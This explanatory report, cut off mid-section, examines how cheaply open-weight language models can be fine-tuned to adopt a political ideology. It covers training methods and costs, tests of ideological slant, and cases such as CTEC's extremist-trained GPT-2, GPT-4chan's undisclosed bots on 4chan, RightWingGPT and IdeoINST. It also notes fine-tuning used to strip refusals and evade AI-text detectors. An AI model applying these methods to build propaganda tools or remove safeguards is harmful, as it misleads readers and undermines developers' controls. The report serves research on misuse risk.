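# Cheap ideological fine-tuning of open-weight language models

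## What it means to train an ideology into an open-weight model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks a token, and repeats. Its output depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People usually alter one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Companies fine-tune models to answer customers or summarise contracts. Someone can use the same procedure to train a model on answers written from one political point of view, hoping that it will then argue from that point of view without being instructed to.

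Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, researchers have worried that extremists or governments could fine-tune language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Whether they are right depends on computing costs, how models behave after training, and how readers respond to the output.

### Open weights in late 2026

Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Someone who wants to change a model's politics hardly needs that recipe, because fine-tuning starts from the finished parameters. The developer's loss of control matters more. Companies with closed models also sell fine-tuning, and Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) named OpenAI,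 Google and Anthropic among the firms that offered it or planned to. Their customers have to send the training examples to the company, which can inspect them, refuse the job or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. The Stanford brief also reported that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model, sometimes without the user intending it.

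The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the date a closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited an October score of 55 for Kimi on a different index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January at four months, and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven. The essay *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train towards tests they can see.

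A person with a rented graphics card would fine-tune a much smaller model than the flagships. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, just storing them takes 2.8 terabytes, the memory of thirty-five 80-gigabyte cards. Experiments on ideology use far smaller models. For *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and versions of Mistral and Llama-3. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. A year's delay probably matters very little for writing a fluent political article, though it would matter a good deal for finding software vulnerabilities.

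### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The trainer supplies pairs, each made of an input x (say, a question) and an example answer y, and the software adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce y when it receives x. Formally it maximises the sum, over all pairs and over every token in each answer, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the example answer, given the question and the answer so far. Suppose the question is whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the example answer begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.1, that token contributes −2.3 to the sum. Training might push the probability up to 0.6, and the contribution to −0.5.

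Nothing in this formula refers to politics. The training raises the probability of particular words after particular questions. As a side effect, a stance learned on one subject may spread to subjects absent from the training data, such as immigration or foreign aid. This report calls that spread ideological generalisation. Its strength matters a great deal because nobody can write a training example for every question a user might ask.

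Preference optimisation works from comparisons. The trainer supplies two answers to the same question and marks one as better. In the common version, direct preference optimisation, the software maximises

log σ( β [ log P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, P₀ the model before training, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how strongly the method ties the new model to the old one. In words: make the preferred answer more likely than it used to be, by a wider margin than the rejected one. Developers use such methods to make chatbots polite and helpful. A partisan could mark the conservative answer as better every time, or the socialist one. The contrast carries information that a lone example lacks, because it shows which answer the new one should displace, but the trainer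 needs two answers for each question.

Either method can change all of a model's parameters. That takes a lot of memory, since the software has to keep track of how each parameter is changing. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of the burden by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters fixed. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed replacing a matrix W with

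W + BA,

where W stays frozen and only B and A change. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number r, the rank, is small. One of the large matrices in GPT-3, the model on which Hu and colleagues ran their biggest tests, measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too, and training begins from exactly the model that the developer released.

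This works if the change that a new task requires is simple in structure, even in a complex model. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their language tasks. For GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the size of the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The tasks included summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, so the results don't show whether so small a change can give a model a political outlook. If it can, an ideology can be stored in a file about the size of a few photographs. An operator can then switch one copy of the model between a socialist add-on and a nationalist one, or add BA to W permanently, after which the model runs exactly as fast as the original.

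### What a training run costs

By a standard rule of thumb, a training run takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens arithmetic operations. Reading each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how the parameters should change takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each, with three passes through the examples, involves processing 900,000 tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for real software, it needs just under six minutes. A model with 70 billion parameters needs proportionally more computation, about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which takes about 50 minutes on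 one A100.

Rental prices for identical hardware vary widely. Thunder Compute, a cloud vendor, compared rates for the 40-gigabyte A100 in late November 2026 and found that they ranged from $0.59 an hour at the cheapest provider to $3.67 at Google Cloud. The marketplace Akash Network reported that its own average for the 80-gigabyte version was $1.49 an hour in early November.

| Model size | A100 time | At $0.59 an hour | At $1.49 an hour | At $3.67 an hour |
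|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.8 minutes | $0.06 | $0.14 | $0.35 |
| 70 billion parameters | 50 minutes | $0.50 | $1.25 | $3.09 |

If anything, these figures are a little high. LoRA skips part of the work for the frozen parameters, and Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens a second per card on GPT-3 against 32.5 for full fine-tuning, which cuts the time by a quarter. The newer H100 costs more per hour but has about three times the peak speed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October. At the transaction price and the same 40% utilisation, the small run costs about 8 cents. It would have cost about 20 cents in the second half of 2023, when the H100 price series in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was at $6.62.

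Fine-tuning is so cheap because the model's developer has already paid for pretraining, which is the expensive part. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 17 million times as many as in the example.

The calculation leaves out most of what a real project would spend, starting with memory. Full fine-tuning in the usual setup takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for the small model. That is more than a single A100 can hold, so the six-minute run on one card is possible only with LoRA or a similar method. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes just to load at two bytes per parameter, so it requires at least two of the larger cards, and in practice more. Splitting the work among them reduces efficiency somewhat.

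Someone also has to write the examples. A thousand answers of 300 tokens come to roughly 225,000 words, which would take a person 225 hours at a thousand words an hour. Another language model could write them for about $3 at $10 per million output tokens, the price Willison gave for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though someone would still have to check that the content is right. First attempts at training often fail, but twenty tries at $1.49 an hour cost $3 for the small model and $25 for the large one. Running the finished model costs more than training it. Akash Network puts the cost of renting an A100 around the clock at $1,073 a month, which would pay for about 7,500 of the small training runs. For anyone who can afford to run the model, the computing cost of training is therefore close to nothing, but suitable text and the skill to tell whether the training worked remain scarce.

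### Propaganda on request, role-play and changed defaults

A model that writes far-right propaganda on request does not by itself show that ideological training worked, because the same model will often write a leaflet for the opposite side. A news story about a far-right chatbot may concern a model of this kind. The extreme case is an uncensored model, meaning an open-weight model altered so that it no longer declines harmful requests. The alteration widens the range of requests it fulfils to nearly anything, but its answer to a plain question about immigration may be as bland as before.

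Another story may be about an ordinary model playing a part. In the research that Paschalides and colleagues review, a typical instruction is "You are a Republican politician." Few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few examples in its input without training it, has a similar effect. Role-play is free to set up and ends as soon as someone deletes the instruction.

Training an ideology into a model means changing its default behavior, so that it gives slanted answers to neutral questions without being given a role or examples. Paschalides and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with and without explicit instructions, and report that training produced most of the effect and instructions added only a little. However, they started from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

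For many purposes, the difference between role-play and changed defaults does not matter in practice. An operator who generates articles and posts them under invented names controls every prompt and can include the instruction each time. The operator of a public chatbot can do the same with a hidden instruction. Changed defaults matter most when other people download the model and write their own prompts. They may also matter if a trained-in slant survives long conversations and unusual questions better than an instruction does.

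### Commitment and how to detect it

Commitment here means how far a trained-in view persists across topics, tasks, rewordings and counter-argument. It is a pattern in the model's output, and one can measure it without taking a position on whether the model believes anything.

If a model fine-tuned on a thousand free-market answers about tax agrees with "The government should cut taxes" 95% of the time, that is weak evidence that it has adopted the ideology. It may have memorised the training answers or learned to agree with any statement. A better test includes the reverse statement, "The government should raise taxes". If the model agrees with that 60% of the time, much of its agreement with the first statement came from a general tendency to agree. The tester should also reword both statements, change the order of the answer options, and ask about topics the training didn't cover, such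 as trade unions or rent control. A model that has adopted the ideology should show the same slant when it summarises a bill or ranks a list of policies as when it fills in a survey. The tester should also argue against the model's answers for several turns, since chatbots tend to give way under pressure and one that concedes at the first objection would be of little use for propaganda.

The fine-tuned model needs to be compared with others, most obviously the same model before training. A model fine-tuned on an equal amount of apolitical text is just as useful a comparison, because any fine-tuning may change a model's answers a little. A third comparison, the original model given a one-sentence instruction to adopt the ideology, shows how much of the effect prompting alone could produce.

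Researchers most often measure a model's ideology with political questionnaires. The model rates its agreement with a list of statements, and a formula converts the ratings into a position, usually on a left-right axis and often on a second, libertarian-authoritarian one. The ideological shift is the difference between the positions before and after fine-tuning. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat, though a change of wording can alter the result. Paschalides and colleagues added two tests closer to political work. In one, the model ranks statements by how well they fit an ideology. In the other, it votes on bills from the US Congress, and the researchers compare its votes with those of real politicians at the same point on the spectrum. They placed the politicians using a score based on who sponsors whose bills, so members who back similar bills have similar scores. This grounds "left"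 and "right" in what politicians did, but it also makes the measure specific to American party politics, so a model trained on monarchist or anarchist texts, for example, would have no natural place on it.

Paying people to score thousands of free-form answers is expensive, so researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. The judge may be politically biased or rate a forceful tone as an extreme position, so its scores are more trustworthy when researchers have checked a sample against human ratings.

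None of these tests would reveal whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's other abilities, so researchers also measure general capability, the ability to do tasks unrelated to the ideology. A popular test is GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each with a single numerical answer. The leading models of 2026 get nearly all of them right, but the test is still useful for comparing a small model before and after fine-tuning. Its test portion has 1,319 problems, so a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about one percentage point. A drop of one or two points after fine-tuning may therefore be chance, but a drop of ten points means the model has been damaged.

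### The misuse claim

The case for worrying about cheap ideological fine-tuning is a chain of five claims:

1. Training a model to argue from an ideology is cheap, in data and skill as well as in computing.
2. The view holds: the model keeps to it across topics, tasks, rewordings and counter-argument.
3. The model's other abilities survive the training.
4. The output matters, in that it changes what people think or gives a propagandist something worth having.
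5. The available defences fail to prevent this or to make it much harder.

The calculation above settles only the computing half of the first claim. The other claims can be tested against evidence, and they matter more to some users than to others. A spammer who wants ten thousand angry comments can use a model that can no longer do arithmetic and would abandon its position when challenged, because nobody will argue with it. Someone who wants to offer the public a persuasive companion needs the second and third claims to be true.

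The fourth needs a baseline, because propagandists can already hire human writers or prompt an unaltered model, and fine-tuning is harmful only to the extent that it adds to what those methods can do. If a one-line prompt produces equally effective articles, a trained-in ideology could add little harm even if it is cheap and durable. Defences are also a matter of degree. A measure that raised the price of a working partisan model from a few dollars to a few thousand would stop most hobbyists but would not hinder a government.

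## GPT-2 and GPT-4chan: the first models trained on extremist text

Terrorism researchers tested the misuse claim on GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI announced the model that February and released it in stages, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. Meanwhile, it gave several outside groups early access, including the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's account of the release, includes CTEC's results in an appendix by Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie.

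### Four ideologies in GPT-2

CTEC supposed that an extremist group would fine-tune a model on manifesto-length texts to get a tool that kept the ideology of the source but endlessly varied the wording. CTEC thought the group could use it to introduce recruits to a stance, or to signal to existing members by dropping very extreme text into ordinary conversations. Neither use requires a good argument. CTEC reasoned that extremists who flood the comments under a popular video only need to be roughly on topic, and that the slant matters more than the content. If so, even a model as limited as GPT-2 might be good enough.

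The researchers collected four sets of text: white-supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. The sets contained manifestos, speeches, magazine issues and some political philosophy. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set, then prompted each copy with the start of a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of each passage as the next prompt until they had four passages, which they joined into one text. They generated about 50 of these texts with each model, and also generated several dozen texts with no prompt.

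On reading the texts, they saw a clear split along ideological lines. To back this up with numbers they needed a proxy, since nobody had a reliable score for ideology. One proxy was a keyword measure called tf-idf. In its standard form, the score of a word t in a body of text d is

tf(t, d) × log(N / n(t)),

where tf(t, d) is how often the word occurs in d, N is the number of bodies of text under comparison, and n(t) is the number of them that contain the word. With four bodies of text, a word that occurs in all of them scores zero, because log(4/4) = 0, while a word that occurs often in only one scores high. The top ten words for each fine-tuned model mostly belonged to the vocabulary of its ideology. Unaltered GPT-2, given the same treatment, produced top words from a wide mix of subjects.

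The other proxy was topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. One method, set to form four groups, separated the outputs fairly cleanly by ideology. A second method did worse. One of its four word lists is plainly Marxist and another is plainly jihadist, but a third is mostly filler such as "say" and "make", and the fourth has "european" and "nation" alongside "anarchist". CTEC acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic.

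Both proxies measure vocabulary, and a text attacking Christianity shares most of its distinctive words with a text defending it. CTEC ran into this problem when one output of the white-supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity for several lines before returning to hostility to Islam. The researchers traced the passage to a source text that lays out arguments against Christianity to refute them. The model had reproduced the arguments without the refutation. The printed anarchist sample never argues against the state and is a passage on income inequality that could come from a newspaper column. It ranks Canada a close second to the United States but then places it 0.4 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

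The experiment was a weak test of how consistently the models expressed an ideology, because it relied mostly on one prompt and included no reworded questions or counter-arguments. It also didn't check the models' other abilities. It did show that fine-tuning changed GPT-2's default output. The opening phrase favoured no ideology, and a small collection of texts was enough to determine what kind of politics the model produced after it. CTEC planned a survey in which experts and lay readers would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones, which would have come closer to testing whether the output mattered.

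### Detection and the release of the full model

CTEC also ran the texts through Grover, a model that Zellers and colleagues had built to write and detect fake news. Grover had not been trained on output from these fine-tuned models, and it caught far fewer of their texts than of unaltered GPT-2's. It still labelled nearly all human writing correctly, which CTEC found somewhat encouraging. If a detector almost never mislabels human writing, an analyst has reason to suspect an account when even one or two percent of its posts are flagged.

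That works only if false alarms are much rarer still. Suppose a network posts 1,000 machine-written texts and the detector flags 20. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, a network of human writers posting as much would produce about one flag, so 20 would be strong evidence of machine writing. At one in 100, the human writers would produce about ten, and 20 would be much weaker evidence. CTEC described its sample as small, and a small sample is not enough to distinguish between those two error rates.

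OpenAI also found that fine-tuning makes generated text harder to detect. A simple method that used GPT-2 to recognise its own output was right 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews lowered the method's accuracy to 76%. A purpose-built detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest unaltered model. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI had said that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

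OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019 anyway. In its release statement, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse" and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. According to Solaiman and colleagues, they found people discussing misuse, but these people understood little about machine learning and had mostly lost interest by May. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave news stories from the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, which suggested that the last increase in size added little danger. Withholding the model would also have become less effective over time, because other groups had already replicated GPT-2.

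OpenAI therefore accepted that extremists could use GPT-2 in the way CTEC described, but released the model because it had seen nobody trying to do so. This reasoning was reasonable for amateurs on public forums but weaker for governments and organised criminals, whom OpenAI admitted it could hardly observe. Solaiman and colleagues also expected misuse to require less skill over time.

### GPT-3 needed only examples

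Within a year, two of the three CTEC researchers had found a much quicker way to produce such text. OpenAI had built GPT-3, a far larger model, and kept its weights private, so outsiders could use it only through an online service. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested it with few-shot prompting. They gave GPT-3 a few posts, paragraphs or question-and-answer pairs of the kind they wanted, and it produced more like them. To avoid cherry-picking, they printed only results from a first or second attempt.

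Their most informative test concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret satanic elite. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers when asked about it without examples. When the researchers put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, the answers became conspiratorial. So did its answers to further questions, such as ones about vaccines. GPT-3 had evidently learned about the theory in detail during its original training, and three examples were enough to make it express the belief rather than describe it. It could also continue a neo-Nazi forum thread in several distinct voices, and it wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions, with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

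Fine-tuning GPT-2 in 2019 had been slower and less flexible than prompting GPT-3. Training it on manifestos took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and the output sounded like a manifesto whatever the prompt. McGuffie and Newhouse called the fine-tuned models brittle because it was hard to make a white-supremacist one write Islamist text, whereas a GPT-3 user could switch ideologies by replacing a paragraph of the prompt.

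A propagandist who controlled the prompt therefore had much less reason to fine-tune, but still needed access to GPT-3. OpenAI could filter the model's output or shut out a customer, and McGuffie and Newhouse considered the company's precautions strong. They saw the main danger in unregulated copies of GPT-3 without such precautions. On this view, the main concern is any capable model outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone has trained it on extremist text. Fine-tuning still had one advantage, which was that its effects did not depend on examples in the prompt. GPT-3 would have gone back to neutral answers about QAnon as soon as someone deleted the three examples.

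The study provides less evidence about radicalisation than its title suggests. McGuffie and Newhouse took four features of radicalising material from earlier research, including a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They read GPT-3's texts to judge whether they could supply these features, but did not survey other readers. They also noted that researchers still could not say precisely how much online material contributes to violence, and that extremists' habitual distrust might make synthetic text less effective.

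### GPT-4chan and its 30,000 posts

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on the "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/) of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and antisemitic posts are routine. One critic, Kathryn Cramer, argued that he chose GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3.

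The training data came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), a dataset that Papasavva and colleagues compiled for research. It holds 134,529,233 posts from three and a half years. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported 3.3 million threads, or about 41 posts per thread. In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) gives 134 million posts but later mentions "over 3.5 million posts", probably meaning threads. The Next Web reported that Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system, so the model could reply to a discussion as well as produce isolated posts.

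Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient (2022), counted over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. The board received about 150,000 posts a day, so the bots wrote roughly a tenth of that day's posts. Some users suspected government agents. After several days, users concluded that a bot was responsible, mainly because one poster, apparently in the Seychelles, kept appearing in every thread. Kilcher adjusted the bots after their discovery and had them post again.

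Passing for human on /pol/ is relatively easy because most posts are short, so a model doesn't have to sustain an argument, and because a strange remark attracts little attention on a board full of them. Kilcher described some of the bots' statements about themselves as "somewhat incoherent". Overall, he called the model "good, in a terrible sense", because it captured the board's offensiveness, nihilism and distrust of all information.

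The best evidence of a changed default comes from a very small test. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on Hugging Face, where Kilcher had published the model, KCramer described giving the demonstration version four harmless tweets. Three of the four responses went badly wrong, and one turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Unlike GPT-3 when given three examples, the model did this without being asked. But it is hard to call the result ideological generalisation, since the 134 million posts in its training data had already covered almost every subject a user might raise. The users of /pol/ also disagree about ideology, so a model trained to continue their threads learns to write every side of their arguments.

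### The TruthfulQA score

Kilcher compared GPT-4chan with GPT-J on a range of standard tests. In the model's documentation, *GPT-4chan*, he reported the surprising result that it significantly outperformed both GPT-J and GPT-3 on a truthfulness benchmark. Elsewhere he called the model "more truthful".

The benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (2021), has 817 questions on subjects that many people get wrong, such as superstitions. In the original tests, the best model answered 58% of them truthfully, and people answered 94% truthfully. Larger models tended to do worse because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. GPT-4chan scored 0.225 on the multiple-choice version. One of the benchmark's creators pointed out that random guessing scores 0.226, a difference of about one question, so GPT-4chan did no better than chance. GPT-J and GPT-3 had scored even lower because they favored wrong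 answers that reflected popular misconceptions. A recent model from Anthropic had reached 0.31.

According to The Gradient, the score rose because fine-tuning made the model forget some of the misconceptions and answer more randomly. Kurenkov suggested that training GPT-J on random strings would also improve its score. GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but in that test the benchmark counts an irrelevant answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and a model trained on /pol/ gives many irrelevant answers.

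Kilcher later said that his point had been to expose a flaw in the benchmark. Kurenkov could find no place where Kilcher had presented it that way, while Vee accepted it as a legitimate contribution to research. The criticism of the test is fair, whatever Kilcher first intended. But the result is close to worthless as evidence about general capability, because a model can gain points on this test by losing knowledge.

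### Hugging Face's decision and the open letter

Kilcher had told Hugging Face about the model a few weeks before publishing it. The company at first decided to leave it up, provided the documentation and the video carried clear warnings and visitors could not run the model on the site. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, explained in the KCramer thread that researchers could use such a model to learn about forums like 4chan and the limits of existing benchmarks. He also called the experiment of posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate".

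Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, objected in the same thread. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved exposing the forum's users, many of them teenagers, to such posts without their knowledge. She also argued that the model should be available only to researchers who registered and described their project, as is common with medical data. Hugging Face rushed to release a feature for restricting access in this way on 7 June, then disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022), or more than 1,400, according to The Gradient.

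Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept warnings, registration or almost any other condition, and argued that a complete block was a poor solution for research. Hugging Face blocked the model indefinitely. Its staff said they could not find a licence or access procedure that would ensure others used it only for research. Other people had already copied the model elsewhere, so the block did not take it out of circulation.

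On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a statement condemning Kilcher, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* listed IBM, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories' employers. The statement was narrower than much of the criticism online. Liang and Reich accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but condemned Kilcher for using his model to publish 30,000 hateful posts and passing them off as human.

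Kilcher had defended the project earlier in the month, calling it a prank and saying that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language. Above all, he asked his critics for one concrete harm from GPT-4chan that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Kurenkov compared this to publishing a malware toolkit and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had yet reported an attack. He added that Kilcher had withheld the bots' code but released a finished model and the code to run it, which spares a programmer who knows nothing about AI most of the work.

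Kilcher's question is a good one to ask about releasing the model, because the harm of the release depends on what GPT-4chan added to tools that were already public. Kurenkov is right that it saved other people time, but that is a modest addition. The question doesn't justify posting the model's output, because thousands of people read machine-written abuse that they thought was human, and it makes no difference to them that Kilcher could have produced it with another model.

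### Data, coherence and harm

CTEC changed the political slant of GPT-2's output by fine-tuning it on a small collection of text for each ideology, while Kilcher used the entire, much larger collection that Papasavva and colleagues had gathered. Neither project compared different sample sizes, so their results don't show how many examples a trainer needs. Kilcher's project took him about three months even though the model and the data were free to download, and computing was not the main burden in his case either.

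GPT-4chan's output faced a tougher test of coherence than CTEC's. CTEC's long texts lost coherence and sometimes contradicted the ideology, and only the researchers and their software judged them. Kilcher's bots had to fool suspicious regular users and did so for days, though with short posts in a place where incoherence is normal. CTEC published no propaganda, while Kilcher exposed real people to his bots' posts, but nobody measured whether either project's output changed what readers thought or did. The abuse that observers documented came from humans. Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic messages after criticising the project, and Kilcher condemned those messages.

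GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models used in the two projects, simply continued text and had not been trained to refuse requests. Developers have since trained chat models to refuse much of what CTEC asked for, so fine-tuning now has a second use, which is to remove those refusals. Open-weight models have also far surpassed GPT-3. Many uncontrolled equivalents of the kind McGuffie and Newhouse feared now exist, and an extremist can often prompt a downloaded model instead of fine-tuning it. Extremist projects now use both fine-tuning and prompting.

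A little-known developer has recreated GPT-4chan by training a newer open-weight model on over 2 million threads from the same board. The developer grants access case by case, and only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams, much as Oakden-Rayner proposed for the original.

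## RightWingGPT and IdeoINST: how few partisan examples are enough

Eight months after Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on more than 134 million posts, David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, changed a model's politics with 5,282 examples. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, reports that he first gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests and that it scored left of centre on 14. He then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to build its opposite, RightWingGPT, from Davinci, a model in the GPT-3 family. He wanted it to favour traditional family values, low taxes, a strong military and patriotism, and to accept some loss of civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. He chose this mix as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT's answers, he explained in an announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*.

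Rozado started with 354 answers to questions from political tests and a set of longer answers, partly inspired by writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. His brief gives the number of longer answers as 224, but his original announcement, quoted at length in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives it as 489. He then had another OpenAI model reword these answers to produce 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. RightWingGPT was therefore trained on at most 843 separate answers, each in about six versions. Computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300. On tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data, its answers consistently leaned right of centre, and the people he invited to a private demonstration agreed that the model leaned right.

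RightWingGPT was not an open-weight model. Rozado built it to show how cheaply someone could give a chatbot a political bias, not to spread propaganda. He warned that partisan chatbots would attract people looking for confirmation of their views, and argued that AI systems should stay neutral on most questions of value.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) repeated the exercise with 31,848 snippets of right-leaning text and 34,434 of left-leaning text. Each model moved in the intended direction on four tests. The essay *How Chatbots became Political* identifies the starting model as GPT-3.5 Turbo and puts the total training cost at about $2,000. The starting model had also changed, so comparing the old and new RightWingGPT reveals little about the effect of the extra text.

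### A thousand answers on one topic

Rozado's examples ranged over many subjects, so they can't show whether training a model on one subject changes its answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* with a dataset called IdeoINST. It has about 6,000 questions, roughly 1,000 on each of six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. The researchers started with Pew Research Center survey questions, had GPT-4 write similar ones, and discarded any that were too similar to an existing question.

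GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question, each under 100 words and without naming its side. The answers were polite versions of ordinary American party positions. For example, the left-leaning answer on 3D-printed guns was that they should be banned because they are untraceable, while the right-leaning answer was that they should be allowed under the Second Amendment, with rules to prevent misuse.

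To score a model on a topic, the researchers collected its answers and had GPT-4 label each one left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). The bias score S is the average, which simplifies to

S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 right-leaning answers on gender and sexuality, and its answers on the economy also moved right. Before fine-tuning, 83.0% of its answers on the economy leaned left, 16.9% leaned right and 0.1% were neutral. Afterwards, 10.9% leaned left and 69.7% leaned right. The score S, which is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, rose from −0.661 to +0.588, a shift of 1.249 out of a possible 2. GPT-3.5 moved further on the economy after the same training, from −0.779 to +0.749.

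Before training, the researchers had removed gender questions that touched on any of the other five topics, so the model had not seen partisan answers on the economy. The label shares in their appendix give Llama-2-7B's scores on all six topics:

| Topic | Before | After left-leaning gender answers | After right-leaning gender answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.68 | +0.18 |
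| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.09 |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about gender produced a higher score on the economy than on gender. The gender score was low because of how GPT-4, the judge, graded such answers. When it graded the right-leaning gender answers it had written for the dataset, it labelled only 43% of them right-leaning and 49% neutral. The fine-tuned model's answers on gender scored almost the same, at 43% and 48%, so the model had reproduced the slant of its examples about as fully as this judge could detect. Its answers on the economy were more recognisably right-wing than the examples it had learned from, which is hard to explain as copying.

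The starting point also affects the size of the shifts. Llama-2-7B began at −0.83 on race, so left-leaning training could move it by at most 0.17, while right-leaning training could move it across nearly the whole scale.

Ideological generalisation was much less reliable when the training topic was immigration. After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, Llama-2-7B still leaned slightly left on all five other topics, and on guns it moved further left, from −0.06 to −0.25. GPT-3.5, trained on the same answers, leaned right on all five. Chen and colleagues call the models' ability to generalise "startling", which describes GPT-3.5 better than the open-weight Llama-2-7B.

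### 100, 500 and 1,000 examples

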